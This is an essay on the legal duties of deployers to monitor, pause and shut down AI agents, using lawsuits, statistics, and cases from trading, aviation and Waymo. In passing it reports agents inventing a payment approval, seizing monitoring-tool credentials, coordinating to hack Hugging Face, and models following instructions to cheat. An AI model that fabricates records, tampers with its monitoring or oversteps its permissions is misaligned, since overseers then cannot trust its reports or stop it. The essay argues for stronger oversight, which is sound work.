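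This suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems. They will have to persuade the court that each practice breaks an existing law or is unfair. No statute plainly forbids a company from trying to build superintelligence. As private parties, the plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the practices.

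The warnings in this case come mostly from the companies themselves. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a recent stock-market filing in which Anthropic said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Finally, it lists things agents have already done, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

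On this basis, they allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". In *Tiffany*, general knowledge of this kind was not enough to make eBay liable. That doesn't defeat their claim, because the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require knowledge of a specific wrong. But Amodei's estimate concerns the future of AI as a whole, so it does very little to help a court decide whether Anthropic should have stopped a particular agent in July.

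Using such warnings as evidence also gives companies a reason to stop issuing them, and outsiders would then know less about the risks. But it would be strange if a business could protect itself by warning that its product might kill everyone and then carrying on. The answer may be to give more weight to what companies did after a specific incident than to what their executives predicted in interviews.

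By 13 November, none of the companies had filed a response and no court had ruled. The companies will probably argue that a decision to halt an industry belongs to Congress or the state legislature, and many judges would agree. Even if the plaintiffs won, an order against new models would not necessarily stop agents that are already running, so a deployer could obey the order and still keep running an agent that had misbehaved.

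## How much monitoring should a deployer owe?

OpenAI's failure to monitor its hacking tests makes LASST's lawsuit harder to win, and the same problem arises under any rule that depends on what the deployer knew. Monitoring helps a deployer prevent harm, but it also creates evidence against the deployer if the harm happens anyway.

Ramakrishnan compares the problem with lawsuits over toxic chemicals. A company that investigates its product can point to that work as proof of care. But the same records may help an injured person prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of chemicals and cars have a reason to investigate anyway, because regulators can demand it, but AI developers mostly have no such regulator.

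### What looking costs

Suppose an agent could cause an outsider a loss of $1,000,000. The chance of this in any year is 10% without monitoring and 4% with it, because monitoring lets staff stop some problems in time. Monitoring costs $20,000 a year and reduces expected annual losses by $60,000 (6% of $1,000,000). Whether the deployer will pay for it depends on what the law makes the deployer liable for.

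| The deployer is liable for | Expected yearly cost without monitoring | Expected yearly cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Only losses it knowingly allowed | $0 | $20,000 to $60,000 |
| Every loss (strict liability) | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Losses after it failed to monitor (negligence) | $100,000 | $20,000 |

If only actual knowledge counts, a deployer that doesn't monitor pays nothing, while one that does pays $20,000, plus compensation whenever its monitor raised an alarm and staff failed to act in time. If all the remaining losses followed such alarms, compensation would add $40,000 (4% of $1,000,000). The willful blindness doctrine doesn't solve this problem, because a deployer with no monitoring may never suspect anything.

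Strict liability and negligence both make monitoring the cheaper choice for the deployer. Under strict liability, the deployer also pays for the remaining $40,000 in losses that monitoring couldn't prevent. Under negligence, injured people bear those losses if the deployer monitored properly.

These figures assume that the deployer cares only about money, can pay for any loss, and hears about misbehaviour only through its own monitoring. They also assume that injured people always find out who harmed them and sue, and that courts make no mistakes.

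Strict liability works less well without those assumptions. Suppose only half of injured people could trace their losses without the deployer's records, but all of them could with the records. The deployer would expect to pay $60,000 if it monitored and only $50,000 if it didn't. Under negligence, it would expect to pay $20,000 if it monitored and $50,000 if it didn't, so it would still choose to monitor.

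Strict liability may not lead a deployer to monitor if it can't pay for the harm its agent causes. A firm with only $300,000 can't lose more than that, so under strict liability its expected cost is $30,000 without monitoring and about $32,000 with it. Under negligence, its expected cost is $30,000 without monitoring and $20,000 with it, so it would monitor. Ramakrishnan makes the same argument about AI developers, whose models might do more damage than any company could pay for. He adds that a company facing a ruinous claim may take bigger risks in the hope of earning its way out. A deployer facing such a claim has little to lose by leaving a faulty agent on.

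Negligence comes out best here, but only because the example assumes that a court can tell whether the deployer monitored enough.

### Do people avoid looking?

Psychologists and economists have found that many people avoid unwelcome information even when they face no legal liability. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Kuang, Dana and Weber asked participants to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. The choice also determined whether a stranger got $1 or $5, but participants couldn't see which option was better for the stranger unless they clicked a button, which was free. Grossman and Hua report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025) that 44% chose without clicking. People who saw all the payoffs from the start were more generous. Larson and Capra confirmed the result in a double-blind version in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009).

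*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, pooled studies covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40% of them avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. People who could choose whether to find out made generous choices 15.6 percentage points less often than people who were simply told. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vu reports a drop from 55% to 39%.

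Some of those people may have been distracted or confused by the experiment. But people who chose to look were 7 percentage points more generous than people who were told without asking, which Vu treats as evidence that confusion and distraction aren't the full explanation. If people stayed ignorant only by accident, those who looked would be no more generous than anyone else.

Grossman and Hua report that the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies, and that some researchers found no effect, including in Norway. Time pressure makes avoidance more common, and so does making ignorance the default. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose whether to look, and fell further when they were shown the information unless they declined it.

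People who delegate to software can also avoid spelling out what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid 597 people according to the results they reported for ten die rolls, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. The others told a simple program how to report for them:

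- When participants had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6", about 75% chose honest reporting.
- When they picked a set of examples for the program to learn from, about 50% picked the honest set.
- When they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy.

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. An owner who tells her agent to "collect as much as you can" is more like someone setting the dial than someone writing the rules.

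Köbis and colleagues also let participants choose an agent after seeing its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A deployer who reads an agent's record and keeps the agent makes a similar choice.

In other experiments, people acting as agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Language models obeyed most of these instructions. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, an employer who replaces clerks with software may lose the safeguard of having clerks who object.

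None of these studies measured what companies do. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, with no customers, lawyers or colleagues. A company has a reputation to protect and may employ people to look for problems, but it also has much more money at stake and many employees who can each assume that somebody else is checking. Reading a log also takes more work than pressing a button, so a deployer may leave it unread for that reason alone. The experiments are good evidence that avoidance is common and that defaults and vague goals affect it, but they don't show what share of deployers avoid reading their logs.

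### Making it safer to look

The most direct remedy is a duty to inspect, which puts a deployer at fault for not looking. Article 26 will impose a limited version for high-risk uses in the EU, and existing negligence law may support a wider one. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions, so a deployer can't use its agent's unpredictability as an excuse. They also believe that staff in most organisations use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They give no figures, but if they are even partly right, many deployers would first have to find out which agents they have.

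The research on defaults suggests how to write such a duty. If the owner of the building-materials firm only has to keep a log available, she can easily put off opening it. If the software sends her a list of yesterday's debits each morning, she has to make an effort to avoid it, though she could still approve the list every day without reading it.

A court could also hold missing records against the deployer. Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that when logs are missing or selective, a court could assume the worst about their contents, which lawyers call an adverse inference, or make whoever controlled the logging disprove the claim. American federal courts can already draw an adverse inference when a party deliberately destroys electronic evidence to keep it from an opponent. Yao's proposal would also cover cases where nobody set up logging.

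A customer who proves that a deployer failed to monitor must usually also prove that monitoring would probably have prevented her loss. In the $1,000,000 example, monitoring would have prevented six losses in ten, so she can succeed. But suppose the only monitoring on the market cut the yearly risk from 10% to 6%. It would have prevented only four losses in ten, and without a log of what happened in her case, she would lose. So would every other customer in her position, even though careless deployers had caused four in ten of their losses. Making the deployer disprove the claim would avoid that result, although deployers would then pay for some losses that monitoring couldn't have prevented.

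An adverse inference from missing logs gives deployers a reason to keep logs, but it doesn't make anyone read them. It should also apply only to the party that controlled the records. It would be unfair to assume the worst about the owner because her software supplier kept no logs, unless she could have chosen a product that kept them.

### Rewarding those who report themselves

Regulators can also be more lenient with deployers that find a problem and report it promptly. The US Environmental Protection Agency has done this with polluters since 1995. Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* explains that the agency's Audit Policy reduces or removes civil penalties for violations that a facility finds through a documented self-audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days.

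Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. On average, those that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But both effects appeared only at facilities that already had clean records, with no measurable improvement at those with a history of violations.

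The facilities had volunteered, so the study can't fully separate the effect of self-policing from the effect of which companies chose to take part. Companies have also mostly used the policy to report relatively minor violations, so it is weak evidence of how a laboratory would behave after its agents had broken into another company. The study still suggests that leniency should depend on the deployer's record. A deployer might get a reduced penalty the first time it promptly reports a violation, while one that had ignored earlier warnings would face closer inspection even after promising to monitor itself.

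Leniency should reduce a deployer's penalties but not the compensation it owes, since the injured customer did nothing to justify receiving less. Only deployers that come forward before someone else exposes them should qualify. OpenAI would not qualify for leniency over its agents' use of the German programming wiki, because it did not confirm that use until Reuters had reported it.

Ramakrishnan suggests that a legislature could instead impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not employed independent investigators. It could also make directors and officers personally liable for catastrophes. He doubts that these measures would fully overcome the incentive to avoid investigating, and concludes that the law must require investigation before harm occurs.

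### Letting outsiders investigate

METR wants AI companies to log every incident systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Investigators would ask what the agents did, which safeguards were on, and whether the agents had deceived people or worked together. They would then trace the cause, perhaps to a particular training run, and judge whether the planned fix would work.

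For that, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. METR's investigation at OpenAI fell short because its researchers couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

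Outside review can work without publishing a company's secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared confidential information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where noted, the report left out nothing important to its conclusions. The evidence included incidents that companies had reported to METR privately (METR, 2026), and outsiders might otherwise never have heard of them.

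This remedy suits large developers and the most serious incidents. A building-materials firm doesn't need a research team to investigate a £3,000 debit, and it has no training data to share with such a team. Having an accountant compare the agent's payments with the ledger once a quarter would be a reasonable equivalent.

A duty to inspect should be the main remedy, because it is the only one of the four that requires someone to check the agent before anything goes wrong. The other three mostly make that duty harder to evade.

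### What a monitoring duty could contain

No court or regulator has set a general standard for monitoring agents, so the details below are proposals.

Yao would require records of the instructions an agent receives, the tools it uses, its permissions and the approvals people give, stored so that later changes can be detected. He describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the man slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The man eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The agent's messages would show that it accepted the deal, but a separate record of approvals would be needed to show that it did so without his approval.

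The agent must not be able to write or alter the record used to monitor it. At OpenAI, agents obtained the monitoring tool's credentials. The building-materials firm's agent has already invented an approval, so the owner needs managers to approve debits through a system the agent can't use. Customers also need a way to complain that doesn't go through the agent's inbox.

Software can check every run, and a person can read the ones it flags, plus a random sample of the rest in case the software missed something. That person's bonus should not depend on the agent's results, and they need a list of earlier incidents. The staff who traced the network scanning on 27 June could have judged it much better if they had known that agents had reached the internet in May.

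The possible loss is roughly the damage an agent can do in an hour multiplied by the hours before somebody stops it. If the owner's agent can debit up to £2,000 an hour, and she could refund £10,000 without serious trouble, an alert has five hours to reach someone who can stop the agent. In the five and a half hours before OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July, agents read nearly three stored secrets a minute. Knight Capital lost over $10 million a minute. A person reading alerts can't protect against software that fast, so the deployer needs automatic limits on what it can do.

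How much monitoring a deployer owes should depend mostly on what the agent has the power to do. A firm whose agent only drafts letters that a clerk reads and sends may need no more than a basic record. A firm whose agent takes money from customers should have a daily list of payments and a person to handle complaints. A laboratory testing whether agents can hack should have continuous monitoring and someone on duty, including at weekends, who can stop the test without asking permission.

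A deployer's size should affect how it meets the duty to monitor but not whether it has that duty, because the customer loses the same £3,000 whether the deployer is large or small. A large bank can build its own monitoring team, while a small firm can buy the service or check its bank statement.

### How many runs somebody has to read

Suppose the owner wants to know whether her agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in 1,000. She picks runs at random, has somebody read them, and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row would be 0.999^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower, that chance must be no more than 5%:

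n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

She therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs. At 20 jobs a day, that takes her agent 30 working weeks. Reading the runs at two minutes each would take 100 hours. If one run turned out to be bad, she would need about 4,750 runs in total, with no other bad ones, to reach the same conclusion.

Reviewers also miss bad runs. If they catch only 80%, she needs about 3,750 clean runs (3,000 ÷ 0.8), and if they catch half, she needs about 6,000. She can't know the catch rate without testing it, for instance by mixing known bad runs into the ones they review.

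A less ambitious goal is to be 95% confident that her agent cheats less often than the 0.8% Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra. That takes only about 375 runs with no cheating, or just under four weeks of the agent's work.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent and that the agent doesn't change. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, the deployer has to start counting again. Clustering is a bigger problem. If the 3,000 runs came in 30 all-or-nothing batches of 100, she would have only 30 independent observations, which would put the rate below about 10% rather than 0.1%.

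Sampling estimates how often an agent goes wrong but is a poor way to catch any particular failure. A reviewer who reads 5% of the runs has a 5% chance of seeing the one in which the agent empties a customer's account. A sensible duty would therefore require the owner to check every debit against the ledger, which software can do easily, and to sample the agent's other work.

### Privacy, cost and small firms

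Privacy can be a good reason not to read a log. It is also a reason to record less, because anyone who breaks into a detailed log gets private information about everyone in it. European data protection law requires businesses to collect no more personal data than they need.

The owner should still keep records, but design them to limit how much of the inbox people read. She can check a debit by its amount, date and invoice number without seeing the other messages. She can let software search the full messages, allow a person to open one only after an alert, and delete old records once the time for complaints has passed. Privacy is hardest to protect when the agent's misconduct is in the messages themselves, such as a false reply to a customer, because somebody has to read them.

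Cost also limits the duty. In a 1947 opinion, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. By that test, a deployer should pay up to $60,000 a year for the monitoring in the $1,000,000 example. If the possible loss were only $100,000, the same monitoring would cost $20,000 and prevent $6,000 of expected losses, so the deployer could reasonably choose something cheaper.

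The owner of a small firm can't inspect the model, so she should have to monitor what she can see, which is what the agent did and what happened to her customers' money. The developer should investigate why it happened, and the supplier between them should have to give her usable logs and pass on warnings.

If no supplier offers a deployer a way to monitor an agent, she can still decide what to let it do. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence covers the decision to carry on an activity as well as the care taken in doing it. He cites Lord Reid, who said in a 1951 case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground that people should not play cricket on a ground if they can't do so without creating a substantial risk. By the same reasoning, a deployer who can't monitor an agent shouldn't connect it to her customers' bank accounts.

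## When should a deployer stop an agent, and when may it restart?

A deployer that monitors its agent well will eventually find something wrong and have to decide whether to switch it off. There is no general rule yet for when to switch off an AI agent. However, older cases establish that someone who creates a danger must do something about it, and stock trading, aviation and driverless taxis offer some experience of when to stop.

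### The man who went back to sleep

James Miller was squatting in an empty house. One night, after a few drinks, he fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress on fire. He moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The fire damaged the house, and a court convicted him of arson.

In *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant* (1983), usually called *R v Miller*, the House of Lords held that starting a fire by accident and then deliberately leaving it could amount to a criminal offence. Lord Diplock, in a passage reproduced in the case summary *Regina v Miller*, saw no reason to excuse someone who fails to take steps within his power "to counteract a danger that one has oneself created". The prosecution must still prove the state of mind that the offence requires.

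This largely answers any argument by the owner of the building-materials firm that she did nothing. She may have had no reason to expect a wrongful debit when she switched the agent on, just as Miller didn't mean to set fire to his bed. But once she knows about the debits and can stop them, leaving the agent on is conduct she may have to answer for.

Miller saw the flames, so he knew of the danger. The English Court of Appeal went further in *R v Evans* (2009), where a woman supplied heroin to her half-sister, who overdosed, and didn't call for help. The court held that a duty to act normally arises when a person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that a situation she helped to create has become life-threatening. *Evans* concerned gross negligence manslaughter, so it wouldn't help a prosecutor whose offence requires knowledge.

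American civil law has a similar rule in section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. If a person's conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm, she must take reasonable care to prevent or limit that harm, even if the conduct was blameless at first. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor, gives an example in a 2025 review on the website Jotwell. A man lends his neighbour a car he reasonably believes is sound. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish, but he doesn't tell the neighbour. If the brakes fail the next morning, the neighbour can hold him liable.

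The rule covers only physical harm, so it could apply to a hospital's drug orders but not to a customer's loss of £3,000. The customer would need an ordinary negligence claim. The harm must also be typical of the conduct. For example, a man who takes a friend to a basketball game has no duty under section 39 to help when the friend slips on the stairs. Engstrom adds that 32 American jurisdictions have adopted the rule, but only courts in Texas and West Virginia cite it often, so there are few decisions on how much care it requires.

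Reasonable care sometimes requires very little. A driver whose car has stalled may be right to sit still and wait. Miller's fire did nobody any good, so the only sensible thing to do was put it out or call someone who could. But the owner's agent is also useful because it pays her suppliers, and a milder step might protect her customers just as well as switching it off.

### Steps short of a shutdown

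The mildest useful step is to take away the power that the agent misused. The owner can cancel the agent's direct-debit access and let it keep paying suppliers. She should do this at the bank rather than in the agent's instructions, because the agent has already broken an instruction. Removing that access works well if the fault affects only debits. If she doesn't know the cause, she should cap the supplier payments too.

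Requiring a person's approval keeps the agent useful, but the approver can make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, says in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that the car sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

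Nobody was hurt, but the car had already stopped correctly when the person checking it sent it on. The owner should therefore show her manager the invoice and the ledger entry before he approves a debit, instead of a yes-or-no question written by the agent.

A pause stops all the agent's work while the deployer finds out what happened. It is the right step when the deployer doesn't know the cause and so can't tell which permissions to remove. The pause has to cover every copy of the agent and any payments already in the queue, and someone has to save the records before it starts.

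The last step is to withdraw the agent or the model permanently. OpenAI combined several of these steps after the attack on Hugging Face. It reported in August that it had quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and begun restricting internet access from its sandboxes. It was also holding back the release of its next model, Astra, at the time, according to Axios.

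A deployer should generally choose the mildest step that it has good reason to think will prevent a repeat. When it can't tell which step is enough, it should start with a stricter one and relax it as it learns more, because an overly strict step mostly burdens the deployer, while one that is too lenient harms other people. Milder steps also make it easier to act early, since staff may hesitate to raise an alert if they know that any alert will shut down the whole system.

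### Counting incidents

The deployer should set shutdown thresholds, conditions under which it must stop the agent, before an incident begins, because people in the middle of one have many reasons to carry on. "Stop if it misbehaves" is too strict a threshold for minor faults, since every agent will eventually commit one. For these, the deployer needs a way to tell whether the faults are due to chance or to a problem with the agent.

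The statistician Abraham Wald devised a suitable method during the Second World War to test military supplies with as few samples as possible. Suppose the owner can accept one serious incident in 10,000 tasks but not one in 1,000. At 20 tasks a day, the acceptable rate is one incident every two years, and the unacceptable rate is one every ten working weeks. She keeps a running score, starting at zero, of how much better the unacceptable rate explains the agent's record than the acceptable rate does.

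An incident is ten times as likely if the agent is unacceptable, so each one adds:

ln(0.001 ÷ 0.0001) ≈ 2.303

A clean task is very slightly more likely if the agent is acceptable, so each one changes the score by:

ln(0.999 ÷ 0.9999) ≈ −0.0009

She then chooses how often she is willing to be wrong. If she accepts a 5% chance of missing an unacceptable agent and a 5% chance of stopping an acceptable one, she must stop when the score reaches:

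ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.944

One incident isn't enough to reach the limit. Two incidents add 4.605 to the score, which is enough if both happen within about the first 1,840 tasks, or about 18 weeks' work. If the score falls to −2.944, which takes about 3,270 tasks without an incident, the agent passes the test.

These settings treat the two mistakes as equally bad, but leaving a bad agent running is usually worse, because it takes money from customers while a false stop only makes some clerical work for the firm. Suppose she accepts only a 1% chance of missing an unacceptable agent and, in return, a 20% chance of stopping an acceptable one. The limit falls to ln(0.99 ÷ 0.20), or 1.599, and a single incident within about 780 tasks is enough to stop the agent. A deployer has an incentive to choose the more lenient settings, so it should write down its choice before any incident and be ready to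 defend it to the people who would bear the losses.

Wald's test ends with a decision, but the owner has to keep counting for as long as her agent keeps working. If the score could fall indefinitely, good behaviour would offset later misbehaviour. After 3,000 clean tasks, the score would be −2.7, and she would have to wait for a third incident before stopping the agent. The usual solution is to never let the score fall below zero. Any two incidents within about 1,840 tasks of each other then require a stop, whenever they happen. Under the stricter settings, a single incident requires a stop.

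This change also alters the error rates, because an agent that runs for long enough will eventually have two unlucky incidents close together. With the 2.944 limit, an acceptable agent would trigger a false stop about once in 70,000 tasks, or once in 14 years at the owner's pace. An unacceptable one would be stopped after about 2,200 tasks, or five months.

A large deployer can't just copy her figures. At the "acceptable" rate, a company whose agents do 20,000 tasks a day would have two serious incidents a day, and a false stop every three or four days. It should base its acceptable rate on how much harm is acceptable in a year, which will mean a much lower rate per task.

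### When one incident should be enough

The test treats each task as a separate piece of evidence. That was not true of OpenAI's agents in July, when hundreds of them worked together through a message board. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. When agents influence one another like this, a hundred clean tasks may provide no more evidence than one. Misbehaviour by one agent is also evidence about the rest, so the deployer should stop the whole group.

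Hidden misbehaviour is a more serious problem. If reviewers always catch half of all incidents, the owner can correct for it, because the rates she sees are half the true ones. Each apparently clean task should then subtract only 0.00045, and she should stop the agent if two incidents are detected within about 3,690 tasks. But she can't correct for an agent that conceals only some kinds of misbehaviour, because she doesn't know what share she is missing. When she discovers that it invented an approval, she also has reason to doubt the tasks she had counted as clean, and should check them again against bank records that the agent can't alter.

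Counting incidents also fails when a single one could be catastrophic. With the 2.944 limit, the deployer waits for a second incident, which is intolerable if the first could kill someone. The deployer can't rely on a clean record either, because it takes about three million clean tasks to show with 95% confidence that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one task in a million. The owner's agent would need 600 years to complete that many.

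One incident should be enough to stop an agent if it killed or seriously injured someone, caused a loss the deployer can't make good, or came close to doing either. One incident should also be enough if the agent falsified records, interfered with its monitoring, or entered a system without permission, because the deployer can no longer be sure what the agent is doing. Once an agent has produced a false record, its reports are no longer good evidence, whether it did so deliberately or by mistake.

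By this standard, the owner should have removed the agent's direct-debit powers on the day she learned of the invented approval, and OpenAI's on-call staff should have stopped their test on 27 June. A £40 overcharge that the agent recorded accurately can be added to the count.

### Switches on the trading floor

Financial regulators have required something like this for years. Under Article 12 of the EU's Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange it uses. It must also know which algorithm sent each order, so it can stop one algorithm without stopping the others. Some of the agent platforms described earlier can't stop agents individually.

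The regulation also requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it automatically, without relying on anyone to notice the problem or have the courage to act. The algorithm then stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The American equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block orders before they reach an exchange if they exceed set financial limits or look like mistakes. It doesn't mention a kill switch. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost its money, but it didn't prevent the loss, and the Commission penalised the firm under it.

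Trading is an easier case than most office work, because software can measure the size and number of orders more easily than it can recognise a dishonest email. A kill switch can't undo completed trades, just as switching off the owner's agent won't return the £3,000. A trading firm has a strong reason of its own to stop a runaway program, since it bears much of the loss. A deployer whose agent mostly harms outsiders has less reason to stop it, so the case for requiring a switch is stronger.

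### Flying on after the first crash

After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let other 737 MAXs keep flying. A faulty sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle an unexpected dive. The order didn't mention MCAS (Aerospace America, 2019).

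The FAA completed a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. It estimated that unless Boeing fixed the software, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The House Transportation Committee later disclosed this estimate in its report on the aircraft. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying until then.

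The figure of 15 crashes, which makes that decision look indefensible, is based on 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years without a fix. If the risk were the same for every aircraft in every year, that would be one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Even by March 2019 the fleet had only 387 aircraft, which would fly for about 226 aircraft-years in seven months. At that rate, the chance of another crash before the fix was a little over 2%. Some officials might accept that risk for a few months, but few passengers would if asked.

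The estimate was much too optimistic. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later. The FAA's analysis had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough to lose a real aircraft. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

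When the first aircraft crashed, about 240 were in service and the earliest had been flying for some 17 months, so the fleet had accumulated at most 340 aircraft-years. At the FAA's estimated rate of one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, the chance of a crash by then was less than 4%. The comparison is rough, because the estimate allowed for the FAA's order to pilots, but it should also have prompted someone to ask whether the estimate was too low. If an agent does something its deployer had assessed as very unlikely, the deployer should doubt the assessment before blaming bad luck.

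It isn't clear who could have acted on the analysis. It went to a review board in Seattle, and the FAA's head of safety told the committee that he wasn't familiar with the details. There was no preset threshold at which someone had to ground the aircraft or explain why not. The Columbian reported that an independent review by the National Academies later recommended changes to how the FAA analyses risk.

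Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes. A deployer that isn't ready to stop an agent can at least avoid giving it more customers or powers while investigating.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo is both developer and deployer because it writes its own driving software, owns its cars and can take them all off the road. A robotaxi is very different from an office agent, but the choice of whether to stop it is similar, and the public evidence is unusually good because Austin's school buses carry cameras.

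Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the company's problem with this rule to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. After stopping for a bus, a car could wrongly classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on.

The first known case happened on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee approved an urgent fix, which the company installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. The cars kept operating during school runs in the meantime. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November.

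Those 18 days were the best time for a partial pause. Waymo knew the cause and that children were crossing in front of its cars, and it would have needed to keep the cars away from school buses for less than three weeks.

On 20 November, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, wrote to Waymo demanding that it stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo gave assurances about its software updates in a letter of 5 November. In one, a car passed a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

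Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but considered its recent fixes sufficient and refused a request to suspend service. Atlanta's school district made a similar request, according to Education Week (2026).

Both sides overstated their case. The five violations didn't prove that the fix had failed, because some cars didn't get it until 17 November. No driver, human or automated, can guarantee perfect compliance. But Waymo's confidence was premature, because when it refused, the whole fleet had been running the new software for only 18 days, and schools were closed for Thanksgiving for part of that time.

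By 23 January, Austin had recorded 23 violations, including the one in which the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. The count had risen by four in nine weeks, some of them school holidays, compared with about 1.5 a week in the autumn. The fix probably helped, but it didn't end the violations. Talk1370, a local radio station, reported another incident on 25 March, by which time Waymo had expanded its service to 140 square miles of the city.

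In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened a review of whether the fix was adequate. It found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of Austin's published violations came before Waymo's announcement, so the regulator seems to be counting many incidents that the public hasn't heard about.

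Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) cautions that NHTSA has kept the incident total confidential and that opening a review isn't a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket.

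Outsiders can't apply Wald's test here because nobody has published how often Waymo's cars encounter a stopped school bus. Twenty-three violations in 1,000 encounters would be alarming, but 23 in a million might be a better record than human drivers have.

On the evidence available at the time, Waymo could reasonably have refused the district's full demand in November, but it should have offered something narrower. The safety researcher Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. It could also have routed them away from bus stops at school times. After two more violations on 12 and 14 January, it had much less excuse for doing neither, because it knew that its repair had not been enough. That knowledge also matters under the endorsement test.

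### What should reset the count?

A deployer that fixes a fault shouldn't be able to discard the agent's earlier incidents while keeping credit for the tasks it completed without any. The deployer will argue that the incidents no longer count because they involved software that no longer exists. That may be true if the change was large enough, but then the old software's successful tasks don't count either.

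Waymo's experience suggests that a deployer should judge a fix by whether it prevents the harmful outcome, not just by whether it corrects a particular fault. Waymo's November fix addressed cars that moved on to avoid blocking a bus. On 12 January, a car moved on because a person told it there was no bus with active signals. The fix may have cured the fault it targeted, but cars still passed school buses, which puts pupils crossing the road at risk whichever fault is responsible. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

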